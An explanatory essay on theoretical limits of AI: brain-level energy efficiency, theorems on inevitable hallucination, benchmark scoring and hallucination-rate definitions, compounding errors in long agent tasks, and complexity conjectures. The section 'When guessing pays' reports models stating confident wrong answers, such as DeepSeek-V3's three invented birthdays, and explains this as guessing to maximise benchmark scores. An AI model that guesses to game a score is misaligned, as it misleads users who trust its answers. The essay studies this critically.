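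Biology works close to thermal noise in some respects. Jun and colleagues put the energy that living things use to sense their surroundings and make decisions at 10 to 100 $kT$, compared with about 1,000 $kT$ for the most efficient switching in computers at the time.

Critics on LessWrong, including a user called DaemonicSigil in the 2023 post *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, disputed both of Cannell's additions. Reliability requires a high barrier, but the energy that raises the barrier does not have to become heat. The experiments support the critics on this point. Jun and colleagues' bead sat behind a barrier of $13\,kT$, and erasing the bit it stored took little more than $0.7\,kT$.

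The model of wiring has a similar flaw. Moving a bit erases nothing, so the Landauer bound sets no minimum energy per nanometre, as Landauer's own example of mailing a floppy disk suggests. Light in a good optical fibre loses only about 5% of its power per kilometre, which is a trillion nanometres. Still, optical parts are far bulkier than synapses, and Cannell's figure is close to what the metal wires on ordinary chips use. It is a reasonable estimate for that kind of wire, though not a physical limit on all wiring.

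Reversible signalling would save more. When a nerve cell fires, ions flow across its membrane, and the cell then spends energy pumping them back. An adiabatic circuit could instead return most of a signal's energy to its power supply. Cannell set such machines aside as impractical, and the slow progress of reversible chips gives his view some support. But his view is a forecast about engineering, and it could be wrong without any violation of the Landauer bound.

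An AI also doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain to compete with one. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the brain's 20 watts would cost about 5 cents a day. A machine that needed a thousand times as much power for the same work would cost about $48 a day in electricity, roughly what a skilled worker in a rich country earns in an hour.

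## Must a language model hallucinate?

Headlines about inevitable hallucination conflate different kinds of theorems. Xu and colleagues' 2024 theorem concerns what programs can compute, and it holds however much a model learns. Other theorems are statistical and predict how often a model will state falsehoods after the first stage of its training. Neither kind rules out a model that never states a falsehood, because a model can decline to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". Declining makes a model less useful, though, and on some subjects no system can avoid errors without also declining questions that have a definite answer.

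### A different truth for each model

Xu and colleagues count any departure from the one correct output as hallucination. In one of their examples, the question is whether a shark is a fish or a mammal, and the correct output is "Fish." By this definition, a model that replied "A shark is a fish" or "I don't know" would be hallucinating.

Their theorem constructs a truth specifically for a given model to get wrong, so another model may get it entirely right. Suzuki and colleagues proved a stronger version: there is a single truth that every computable model gets wrong on infinitely many inputs. No program can compute that truth, because the program would itself be a model that made no errors. The halting problem is a natural example of such a truth.

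Most questions people ask a chatbot are not like this. Any finite collection of facts, such as every birthday on record, fits in a lookup table that a simple program can read. So theorems about computability can't explain why a chatbot gets a birthday wrong.

The worst case can be more severe for a model that has to learn from examples. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) presents a collection of languages for which an adversary in the language generation game described earlier can stop any generator from ever producing a correct string. The collection must be too large to put in a list, since Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method works for every list of infinite languages.

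### Infinitely many errors, but rare ones

As the earlier example of numbered questions showed, a model can err on infinitely many inputs and still almost never make a mistake in use. Suzuki and colleagues proved that training can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. They allow a prompt to have more than one acceptable answer. Their proof uses a program they call the Rote Memorizer, which stores every prompt in its training data with the answer given there. The program returns the stored answer if a user sends a stored prompt, and nothing otherwise. With enough examples, it has stored nearly every prompt that anyone is likely to send.

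The proof depends on some strong assumptions about the data:

- The training prompts are independent draws from the same distribution as the prompts in use. News events break this assumption, and so do people who search for prompts that cause errors.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. Suzuki and colleagues think it would be enough for the most common answer to each prompt to be acceptable.
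- There is enough data, and the amount can be enormous. For prompts of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their guarantee requires more than $10^{30}$ examples.

To fix the amount of data in advance, the trainer also needs to know something about how long prompts tend to be. Otherwise, for any fixed amount, there is some truth and some distribution of prompts for which the trained model has at least a one-in-three chance of getting a quarter or more of the prompts wrong. Suzuki and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every training method needs exponentially more data as prompts get longer. A better guarantee would have to use the regularities of real language, which their proof does not use.

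The result is therefore a good reply to the claim that computability makes frequent hallucination unavoidable, but it doesn't show that engineers can afford to make hallucination rare. Suzuki and colleagues present the memorizer as a tool for the proof and don't recommend building it. They compare its remaining errors to those in data compression, where engineers ignore errors whose probability they can make as small as they like.

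Under the proof's definition, the memorizer's empty reply to an unfamiliar prompt is usually an error, but it wouldn't mislead anyone. If the training data are clean, the memorizer never outputs a false statement, even when trained on only ten examples.

### Facts that appear only once

Statistical theorems address more directly the mistakes people complain about. A language model first learns to predict a huge body of text. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model, which engineers then adjust in post-training, partly to make it more truthful. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a base model that predicts well will state falsehoods at a certain rate, even if every document it learned from is true.

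Predicting well here means being calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Roughly, a language model is calibrated if statements appear in its output about as often as they do in real text.

The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts, such as who ate what for lunch, and where. Real text describes many lunches that aren't in the model's training data, and a calibrated model must describe unfamiliar lunches about as often as real text does. But nothing in the training data distinguishes the unfamiliar lunches that happened from those that didn't, and far more lunches could have happened than did. Nearly all the model's descriptions of unfamiliar lunches will therefore be false.

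To estimate how often unfamiliar facts come up, Kalai and Vempala used a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher has recorded 1,000 sightings, and 50 species appear only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new.

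If no unseen statement is much likelier to be true than the others, then with at least 99% probability

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge M - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{F}{H} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of training documents, $M$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by $n$, $F$ is the number of true statements of the relevant kind and $H$ is the number of false ones. Take a million posts about lunch, half of which report a lunch that no other post mentions, and suppose there are a million possible false lunches for each true one. A perfectly calibrated model would then make up at least

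$$0.5 - 0 - 0.0003 - 0.007 \approx 49\%$$

of the lunches it describes.

The bound gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic, which follows rules, or about facts that appear many times. Kalai and Vempala include the titles of books and articles among these facts, because publishers, libraries and authors all list them. Yet invented references were among the best-known hallucinations when they wrote, and lawyers had been fined $5,000 for citing court cases that a chatbot made up. Those errors must have had another cause, such as a model too small to store everything it read. Kalai and Vempala also warned that their result "should *not* be taken to mean that hallucination is inevitable", since post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated.

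### From judging statements to generating them

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to all kinds of errors, and to models that answer prompts and can say "I don't know". They showed that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors, picked evenly from all the plausible errors. Let $|\mathcal{E}|$ be the number of plausible errors and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of valid statements. Anyone can turn a base model into a judge for this test by accepting a statement if the model would generate it with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and rejecting it otherwise. The judge can go wrong in two ways:

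- It can accept errors. The model generates each accepted error with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. So if the judge accepts 10% of the errors, the model produces these errors at least 10% of the time.
- It can reject valid statements. If it rejects 10% of them, about 10% of real text consists of statements that the model considers improbable. A calibrated model must then generate improbable statements about 10% of the time. Valid ones can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of this, because each has a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so the rest are errors.

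The judge accepts the errors in the first case and rejects those in the second, so none of them count twice and the two amounts add up. Each kind of item makes up half the test, so the sum is twice the judge's overall error rate:

$$\text{generation error} \ge 2 \times \text{judging error} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often real text and generated text contain statements that the judge would accept. Pretraining tends to make $\delta$ small, because if it isn't zero, scaling the probabilities of accepted statements up or down would improve the model's predictions.

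For example, if someone's birthday isn't in the training data, the judge can only guess whether a date is right, and it will be wrong about half the time. If 20% of questions are about such people, the judge will be wrong about 10% of the time overall, so by the inequality the model gives a false birthday about 20% of the time.

For arbitrary facts of this kind, Kalai and colleagues also proved a more exact bound. Suppose there are 100 million training examples, 20% of them give a birthday that appears nowhere else, and each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays. A perfectly calibrated model must then be wrong at least 18% of the time, and some calibrated model is wrong only about 20% of the time, so the bound is nearly exact. The older formula gives no useful bound here, because its third term alone subtracts $300/364$, or 82 percentage points.

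Some errors come from a weak model rather than missing facts. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, found the correct number, one. A better model can fix this kind of error, but no model, however improved, can reveal a birthday that nobody wrote down.

### When guessing pays

A language model that can't reliably give a person's birthday could answer "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

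Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on the tests that developers use to compare models. On most tests, a correct answer gets one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both get zero. A random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for abstaining.

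They propose that each question state a confidence threshold $t$. A wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points, a correct one would earn 1 point and "I don't know" would earn 0. A model that has probability $p$ of being right can expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

by answering, which is more than zero only if $p$ is greater than $t$. The table gives the expected score for an answer that is 60% or 80% likely to be right.

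| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary scoring) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Under ordinary scoring, both answers are worth giving. At a threshold of 0.75, the model should give only the more likely one, and at 0.9 it should give neither. (The paper prints a cost of 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.)

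The mathematics shows what a model that maximized its test score would do. Whether scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist after post-training is an empirical question, and Kalai and colleagues don't report an experiment in which new scoring rules made a model hallucinate less. Their explanation is plausible, since developers compete on these benchmarks, but a model may also guess because it can't identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

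### What OpenAI did and did not admit

Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI. Computerworld covered it on September 18, 2025, under the headline "OpenAI Admits AI Hallucinations Are Mathematically Inevitable, Not Just Engineering Flaws". According to the passage FlowingData reproduced from the article, the research identified three mathematical factors that made hallucinations inevitable: rare facts, models too limited for the task, and problems too hard to compute. Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI* cites both the paper and the headline and tells students that hallucinations are inevitable.

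OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post published thirteen days before the headline, lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception and responds, "They are not, because language models can abstain when uncertain." In a passage headed "Hallucinations are inevitable only for base models", the paper describes a program that never hallucinates because it looks up a fixed set of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

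The three factors do cause errors, but none of them forces a model to answer. A model asked to break a strong code can say "I don't know", which the paper counts as valid. The headline may have come from confusing hallucination with imperfect accuracy. OpenAI does say that accuracy will never reach 100%, because nobody can determine the answers to some questions.

The word "calibration" has two meanings in this debate, which adds to the confusion. In the theorems, a base model is calibrated if it makes statements about as often as real text does, and a model that never errs can't be calibrated in this sense. People also call a model calibrated if it accurately estimates how likely its own answers are to be right, which it needs to do to abstain sensibly. Post-training can sacrifice the first kind of calibration while trying to improve the second, but it doesn't always succeed. On a multiple-choice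 exam, GPT-4's stated probabilities were well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

OpenAI is right that no theorem makes hallucination inevitable, but a model that "can abstain when uncertain" may still make errors. If its estimates are perfectly accurate and it answers whenever it is at least 90% sure, up to a tenth of its answers can still be wrong. To eliminate errors, it would have to answer only when it was certain, and it might then answer very few questions, like the database program.

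### The price of abstention

A system that replies "I don't know" to everything never hallucinates, but it is useless. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) asked how many questions a system can answer if it must never be wrong.

A question about computer programs shows the difficulty. Each program receives its own text as input. Some print 1 and stop, some print 0 and stop, and others do something else, such as run forever. We want a system that answers "yes" for every program that prints 1 and "no" for every program that prints 0. It may abstain on the others.

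No program can do this and always reply in finite time. If one could, someone could write another program, Spoiler, that takes a program's text and asks the system about it. Spoiler prints 0 if the system replies "yes", and 1 if it replies "no" or abstains. When Spoiler is run on its own text, a "yes" from the system makes it print 0, so the system should have replied "no". Any other reply makes it print 1, so the system should have replied "yes".

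Logicians call two sets like these computably inseparable, because no program can divide items into two groups with all of one set in the first and all of the other in the second. Imamura applies this to mathematics. Given a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, some statements follow from the axioms, some contradict them, and, as Gödel showed, others do neither. A system could reasonably abstain on the last group, but even then, no system that always replies can say "yes" to every provable statement and "no" to every refutable one.

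This differs from the usual halting result because every question the system has to answer can be answered by waiting long enough. A program that prints 1 will eventually print it, and a search through all possible proofs will eventually reach the right one. A system with no deadline could therefore answer all these questions correctly, but it might never reply to the remaining ones. To abstain, the system has to decide when to stop looking, so it may miss answers it would have found by continuing.

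A system that never errs must abstain on infinitely many questions that have findable answers. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could add their answers to a lookup table and complete the system, which is impossible. No such system is the best possible, because a programmer can always add another answer. The theorem therefore does not limit how useful an abstaining system can become.

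Like the theorem of Xu and colleagues, this is a worst-case result, and Imamura points out that it doesn't estimate how often real models hallucinate. It also doesn't apply to every part of mathematics. For arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, a program can determine whether any statement is true or false, so a system could in principle answer every question correctly, though a particular chatbot might not.

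### What a "hallucination rate" divides by

Testers count falsehoods in different ways, so the same results can produce very different falsehood rates. OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. The older model ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

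OpenAI divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions. A user may care more about the share of answers that are wrong, excluding abstentions. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis divides the number of wrong answers by the number of responses that are not correct, so its rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

The firm's main test of this kind is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and abstaining leaves the score unchanged. This is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with the threshold set at 0.5, so answering raises the expected score if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

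In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced its original *AA-Omniscience* test with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version of 3,000 questions that left out ones that had become too easy. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the new test in early December, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference between the two figures implies that it was wrong on about 12% of the questions, and it abstained or gave a partial answer on the other 9%. On the original test, Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 67% and a net score of 43 in September.

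The next table shows all three rates for each model. The Claude figures come from rounded scores, so those in the last column could be off by about six points. The three tests have different questions, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

| Model and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of right and wrong answers | Wrong, of all responses not correct |
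|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 24% | 75% | 1% | 75% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 22% | 26% | 52% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, original AA-Omniscience | 67% | 24% | 9% | 24% | 26% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 12% | 13% | 57% |

The model with the highest net score in December had a hallucination rate of about 57% by the firm's definition, but about one in eight of its answers was false. Someone who read the rate as a share of its answers would wrongly think that most of them were false.

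The firm's rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 60% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and abstains on the other 28%. Its rate is the 12% it got wrong divided by the 40% it didn't get right, or 30%. If it then learns the answers to two-thirds of the questions it used to decline, it makes the same number of errors, but its rate rises to about 56%.

A model that knows little can also get a low rate by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on the original test in September, at 1%. A program that always abstained would score 0%. Partly for this reason, the firm's overall ranking of models counts accuracy and hallucination separately. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on AA-Omniscience a weight of 10% and one minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. A program that always abstained would earn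 5 of these 15 points, while Claude Fable 5.2 earns about 10.

### How far current models have come

When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, it reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The best net score at the time was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus. By September 2026, the best score on the original test was 44, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Models could improve this much by learning more facts or by guessing less, and the net score alone doesn't distinguish between the two.

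Some recent models rarely guess. On the December version of the test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, had the lowest rate, 4%, so it answered no more than about 4% of all the questions wrongly. It wasn't among the three most accurate entries, and the third scored 77%, so it must have abstained or given only a partial answer on at least a fifth of the questions.

Which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. With a penalty of one point per error, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67, and a hypothetical cautious model that gets 60% of the questions right and 2% wrong would score 58. With a penalty of nine points, the strictest rule in the scoring table, Claude scores −29 and the cautious model would score 42. The cautious model scores higher whenever the penalty is more than 1.9 points.

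These numbers don't measure how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. Artificial Analysis chose hard questions and dropped easy ones, whereas many everyday questions concern well-known facts. Memorized test questions seem unlikely to have inflated the results much, since the firm found that average scores across 86 models differed by only 0.2 points between the published and unpublished questions.

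The models also had to answer from memory, because the test allows no tools. Many chatbots can search the web, and a search can find a birthday that the model saw only once in training, or never. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination but point out that it sometimes finds nothing useful. The model must then decide whether to guess, and if its developers reward only correct answers, guessing still earns more reward on average than declining to answer.

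## Are long or hard tasks out of reach?

A model that makes few mistakes on short questions could still be useless for work that takes thousands of steps. Yann LeCun has argued that a language model's errors compound until a long answer is almost certain to be wrong. Sikka and Sikka (2025) argued in *Hallucination Stations* that some tasks need more computation than a language model performs. Complexity theorists have long believed that some problems take any computer a very long time. Each argument starts from sound mathematics but relies on a doubtful assumption about how AI systems work or on a conjecture that may be false.

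### How small errors compound

LeCun presented his argument in lectures in 2023. A language model writes one token, meaning a word or part of a word, at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer somewhere it can't recover from. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct at the end is then

$$(1-e)^n.$$

The same formula can describe an agent, an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions. If each action has a 0.1% chance of ruining the task, the agent gets through 1,000 actions with probability $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. For 10,000 actions, the chance is less than one in 20,000.

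This sets no maximum length, though. An agent has an even chance of completing about $0.69/e$ steps, which is 690 in this example. If engineers cut $e$ tenfold, the number rises to 6,900. To show that long tasks are out of reach, LeCun would need a reason why $e$ can't keep falling.

The formula also assumes that nobody ever repairs an error. Programmers make plenty of mistakes, but they run their code, see it fail and fix it. If the agent in the example caught and fixed nine out of ten of its errors, its chance of completing 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to 90%.

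According to Anthropic, the Claude model that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis wrote 14 million tokens while finding the core algorithm for the refutation. If one bad token had been enough to ruin the work, the model would have needed an error rate of about one in 20 million tokens to have an even chance of success. The model much more likely made many mistakes and abandoned the ideas that didn't work.

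### Voting on every step

Repetition can remove errors even when an agent can't recognize them. Suppose the agent tries each step three times, independently, and goes with the majority. If we assume the worst, that wrong answers always agree with one another, the vote goes wrong whenever at least two tries do. The probability of this is

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 \approx 3e^2,$$

or about three in a million when $e$ is 0.001. The chance of completing all 1,000 steps is then about 99.7%. Three times the work has made errors more than 300 times rarer. John von Neumann used the same principle in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts.

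The calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but three copies of one model with the same prompt may well make the same mistake. Suppose that every copy gets the same one step in 10,000 wrong, and that the other errors remain independent. A single try still fails about 0.1% of the time. But voting can't correct the shared errors, so the chance of completing 1,000 steps is about 90% instead of 99.7%. Over a million steps the agent would make about 100 shared errors, and success would be practically impossible however many times it voted.

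In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi. The puzzle is to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes $2^{20} - 1 = 1{,}048{,}575$ moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate agent and sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

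A lead of three is a strong requirement. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.001 and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the wrong answer gets three votes ahead first with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 999^3},$$

or about one in a billion. Over a million steps, the chance of any error is then about 0.1%. It is also cheap, because most steps need only three votes.

The system made all the moves without an error. Nearly all of the cost came from the first three rounds of votes, as the theory predicted. But a few steps needed many more rounds than the rest, which suggests that some errors were correlated. To reduce these errors, the researchers used "red-flagging", which meant throwing away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these are signs of faulty reasoning, and sampling new ones.

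This result refutes the claim that compounding error makes million-step tasks impossible for language models. But the researchers told the agents which strategy to follow, and each move had one right answer, which made votes easy to count. Votes are harder to count for a task like writing a business plan, because two good plans will rarely match word for word. Voting on the steps also doesn't correct the choice of plan, so an agent might carry out a bad plan flawlessly.

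### How far agents get

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues timed people on a set of tasks, ran agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the agents' success against the time people needed. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed half the time. In early 2025, the best model had a horizon of about 50 minutes. Newer models have gone well past that.

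Horizons had been doubling about every 207 days. The horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter, but it was doubling at almost the same rate, every 204 days. Kwa and colleagues didn't have enough data to measure horizons for very high success rates, such as 95%. They compared failed runs by an older GPT-4 model with those by a newer model, and found the newer one much better at adapting to its mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. Agents still struggled in messier settings, where they got no clear feedback or had to look for relevant information themselves.

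The philosopher Toby Ord found that LeCun's formula fitted these results well (*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, 2025). His explanation is that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need to do the task. An agent with a half-life of one hour would then succeed at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. On this model, each doubling of the horizon means that the failure rate per minute has halved, so $e$ was already falling, which LeCun's argument has to rule out.

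Ord later changed his mind. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, he concluded in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate", and that the rate falls as a task goes on. Analysts had fitted the more flexible curve

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$ and $s$ sets the scale. If $\kappa$ is 1, the failure rate is constant. If $\kappa$ is less than 1, the rate falls with time. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, and at about 0.37 for people.

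The next table gives the success rates these curves predict for tasks of different lengths, measured as multiples of the agent's or person's own 50% horizon.

| Task length | $\kappa = 1$ (constant rate) | $\kappa = 0.75$ (typical of the best models) | $\kappa = 0.37$ (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the horizon | 93% | 88% | 74% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 31% | 41% |
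| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 2% | 20% |

A lower $\kappa$ raises the low odds of success on very long tasks but makes short ones less reliable. METR's 80% horizons also suggest a $\kappa$ below 1. If the failure rate were constant ($\kappa = 1$), the 50% horizon would be only about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon. The measured ratio is four to six, which corresponds to a $\kappa$ of roughly 0.8 to 0.6.

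But a curve like this can appear even if agents don't become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of a hard task and a 10% chance in each hour of an easy one, and half of the tasks are hard. In the first hour, 30% of its runs fail. By the fifth hour, most of the remaining runs are on easy tasks, so only about 13% of them fail in that hour, although the failure rate on each task hasn't changed. Statisticians have known about this effect for decades, and Ord mentioned it in a footnote to his first analysis. Running an agent many times on the same task would help distinguish this effect from a real improvement in reliability.

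*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, in which failure rates rise as an agent goes on and success sometimes collapses within 16 steps that the agent chose for itself. It gives an average reliability of 0.61 per step and projects success rates of 42% for tasks of 8 steps and 24% for tasks of 100. A single reliability of 0.61 would give only 2% after 8 steps, so the projections probably average over settings with very different reliabilities. Whichever pattern holds, the paper's advice that people who run agents measure reliability on their own tasks is sensible, because they can't tell from a good benchmark score how a much longer task will go.

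### A fixed amount of computation

Sikka and Sikka's argument would apply even to a model that made no mistakes along the way. The amount of computation a language model performs to produce one token depends on the length of the text, not on the difficulty of the question. For a text of $N$ tokens, the work grows roughly as $N^2$, but a short prompt can describe a task that needs far more computation. They concluded that models can neither carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity nor verify that someone else has done so correctly.

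A model that has to answer at once faces a real limit. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. For example, a computer can solve some problems in about $N^3$ steps that no computer can solve in about $N^2$.

Their theorem doesn't imply that any particular task is one of these. A task may have a faster method than the textbook one. The textbook way to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications, but in October 2026, OpenAI brought the exponent down to 2.25. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI then proved this exponent to be the best possible for arithmetic circuits, which compute only by adding and multiplying. Bill Gasarch was prepared to believe that 2.25 was optimal if nobody improved on it for 35 days, but it had never occurred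 to him that someone would prove it.

Growth rates also leave out how many operations a particular task takes. Multiplying two $10 \times 10$ matrices by the textbook method takes 1,000 multiplications, while a model with 100 billion parameters typically performs about 200 billion operations for each token. The model has enough computation to find the product, but it may still get it wrong because training may not have taught it to use those operations to multiply matrices.

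### Written reasoning and other programs

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, sometimes at great length. Each new token adds a round of computation, and the model can use what it has already written. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that this makes a large difference in principle. An idealized transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length, if the number of tokens it can write grows in the same way.

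Sikka and Sikka replied that their argument still covers reasoning models. They argued that a single reasoning step may need more computation than the model performs for one token, and that models are allowed far fewer tokens than many hard tasks would take.

The first reason holds only if the model can't split the step into smaller ones, as an ordinary processor does with long calculations. The second is a fair point about the amount of computation required. Trying all $10^{30}$ assignments of a formula with 100 variables would take about $5 \times 10^{18}$ tokens, even if each of the model's 200 billion operations per token checked one assignment. But no existing computer could finish that search either, so this limit isn't specific to language models.

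Researchers are still working out how much a model needs to write out to complete particular tasks. *The Scratchpad Complexity of Autoregressive Multiplication with Hard Attention* (2026) derives bounds on this for multiplication, in models that pick out a limited number of earlier tokens instead of blending all of them. These bounds apply to specified mathematical designs and do not measure how much reasoning deployed systems need.

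A model that can run code can avoid the limit more simply by writing a program to do the calculation. About ten lines of code can list every move in Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle. Sikka and Sikka's argument then covers only the model's part of the system, much as the theorem about shared laser pulses covered only pulses that nobody repaired. The model must still write the right program, but the calculation can be longer than the model could do itself.

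Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a fast way to check whether a matrix $C$ is the product of $A$ and $B$. The checker picks a column $r$ of random 0s and 1s and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. The two always match if $C$ is right and differ at least half the time if $C$ is wrong, so a wrong $C$ passes 20 such tests less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications, while computing the product by the textbook method takes a billion.

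Computer-checked proofs have a similar advantage. The refutation that took a model 14 million tokens to find came with a proof that another program could check line by line. But some answers have no known short check. For example, nobody knows a fast general way to confirm that a route through a list of cities is the shortest, even though it is easy to confirm that the route visits every city.

### Hardness that nobody has proved

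If there is an obstacle to solving problems of this last kind, it would be the same for every computer. But most claims that such problems are hard depend on conjectures, and several of the best-known conjectures were disproved in October 2026.

The OpenAI and Anthropic algorithms described earlier refuted both the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) and its strong form (SETH). SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm for SAT with long enough clauses does much better than trying all $2^n$ assignments. The algorithms also count a formula's solutions, which is at least as hard as determining whether it has one. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, according to Computational Complexity. A month later, Cook (2026) reported a still simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

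SETH had mattered because theorists used it to argue that much easier problems could not be solved faster. They did this by translating SAT into those problems. The orthogonal vectors problem is a good example:

1. Split the formula's $n$ variables into two halves and list all $2^{n/2}$ ways of setting each half.
2. For each setting, write a vector with one entry per clause. The entry is 0 if the setting already satisfies the clause and 1 if it does not.
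3. Look for a vector from the first list and one from the second that never have a 1 in the same place. Together, their settings satisfy every clause.

Each list has $N = 2^{n/2}$ vectors, so comparing every pair takes about $N^2 = 2^n$ steps. If someone could find a matching pair in $N^{1.9}$ steps, they could solve the formula in about $2^{0.95n}$ steps, which SETH ruled out for formulas with long enough clauses. Theorists concluded that no $N^{1.9}$-step matching method existed. A similar translation led to the claim that self-attention needs near-quadratic time.

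### Lost support is not disproof

A fast method for orthogonal vectors would solve SAT quickly, but a fast method for SAT doesn't help with orthogonal vectors. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, nobody has used the new algorithms to find a much faster method for orthogonal vectors. The bound has lost its support from SETH, but it might still be true. The same paper proves, without relying on any conjecture, that circuits with a fixed number of layers can't do much better than exhaustive search when the vectors are moderately long. The proof doesn't cover ordinary computers, but it is stronger evidence for the bound than failed attempts to find a faster method.

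There is some other support. The new algorithms handle clauses of a fixed length. The hypothesis that formulas with clauses of unlimited length take about $2^n$ steps is still open, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The translation above works for clauses of any length, so a much faster method for orthogonal vectors that handled long vectors efficiently would refute this hypothesis as well.

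To show that a bound is false, someone has to beat it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) did this for two other conjectures, the 3SUM conjecture and one about finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network. The table shows the status as of early December 2026.

| Claimed limit | Status |
|---|---|
| 3-SAT takes time $2^{cn}$ for some $c > 0$ | False |
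| 3SUM takes about $n^2$ steps | False; $n^{1.9992}$ is enough |
| Shortest paths between all pairs of $n$ points take about $n^3$ steps | False for whole-number lengths; $n^{2.9995}$ is enough |
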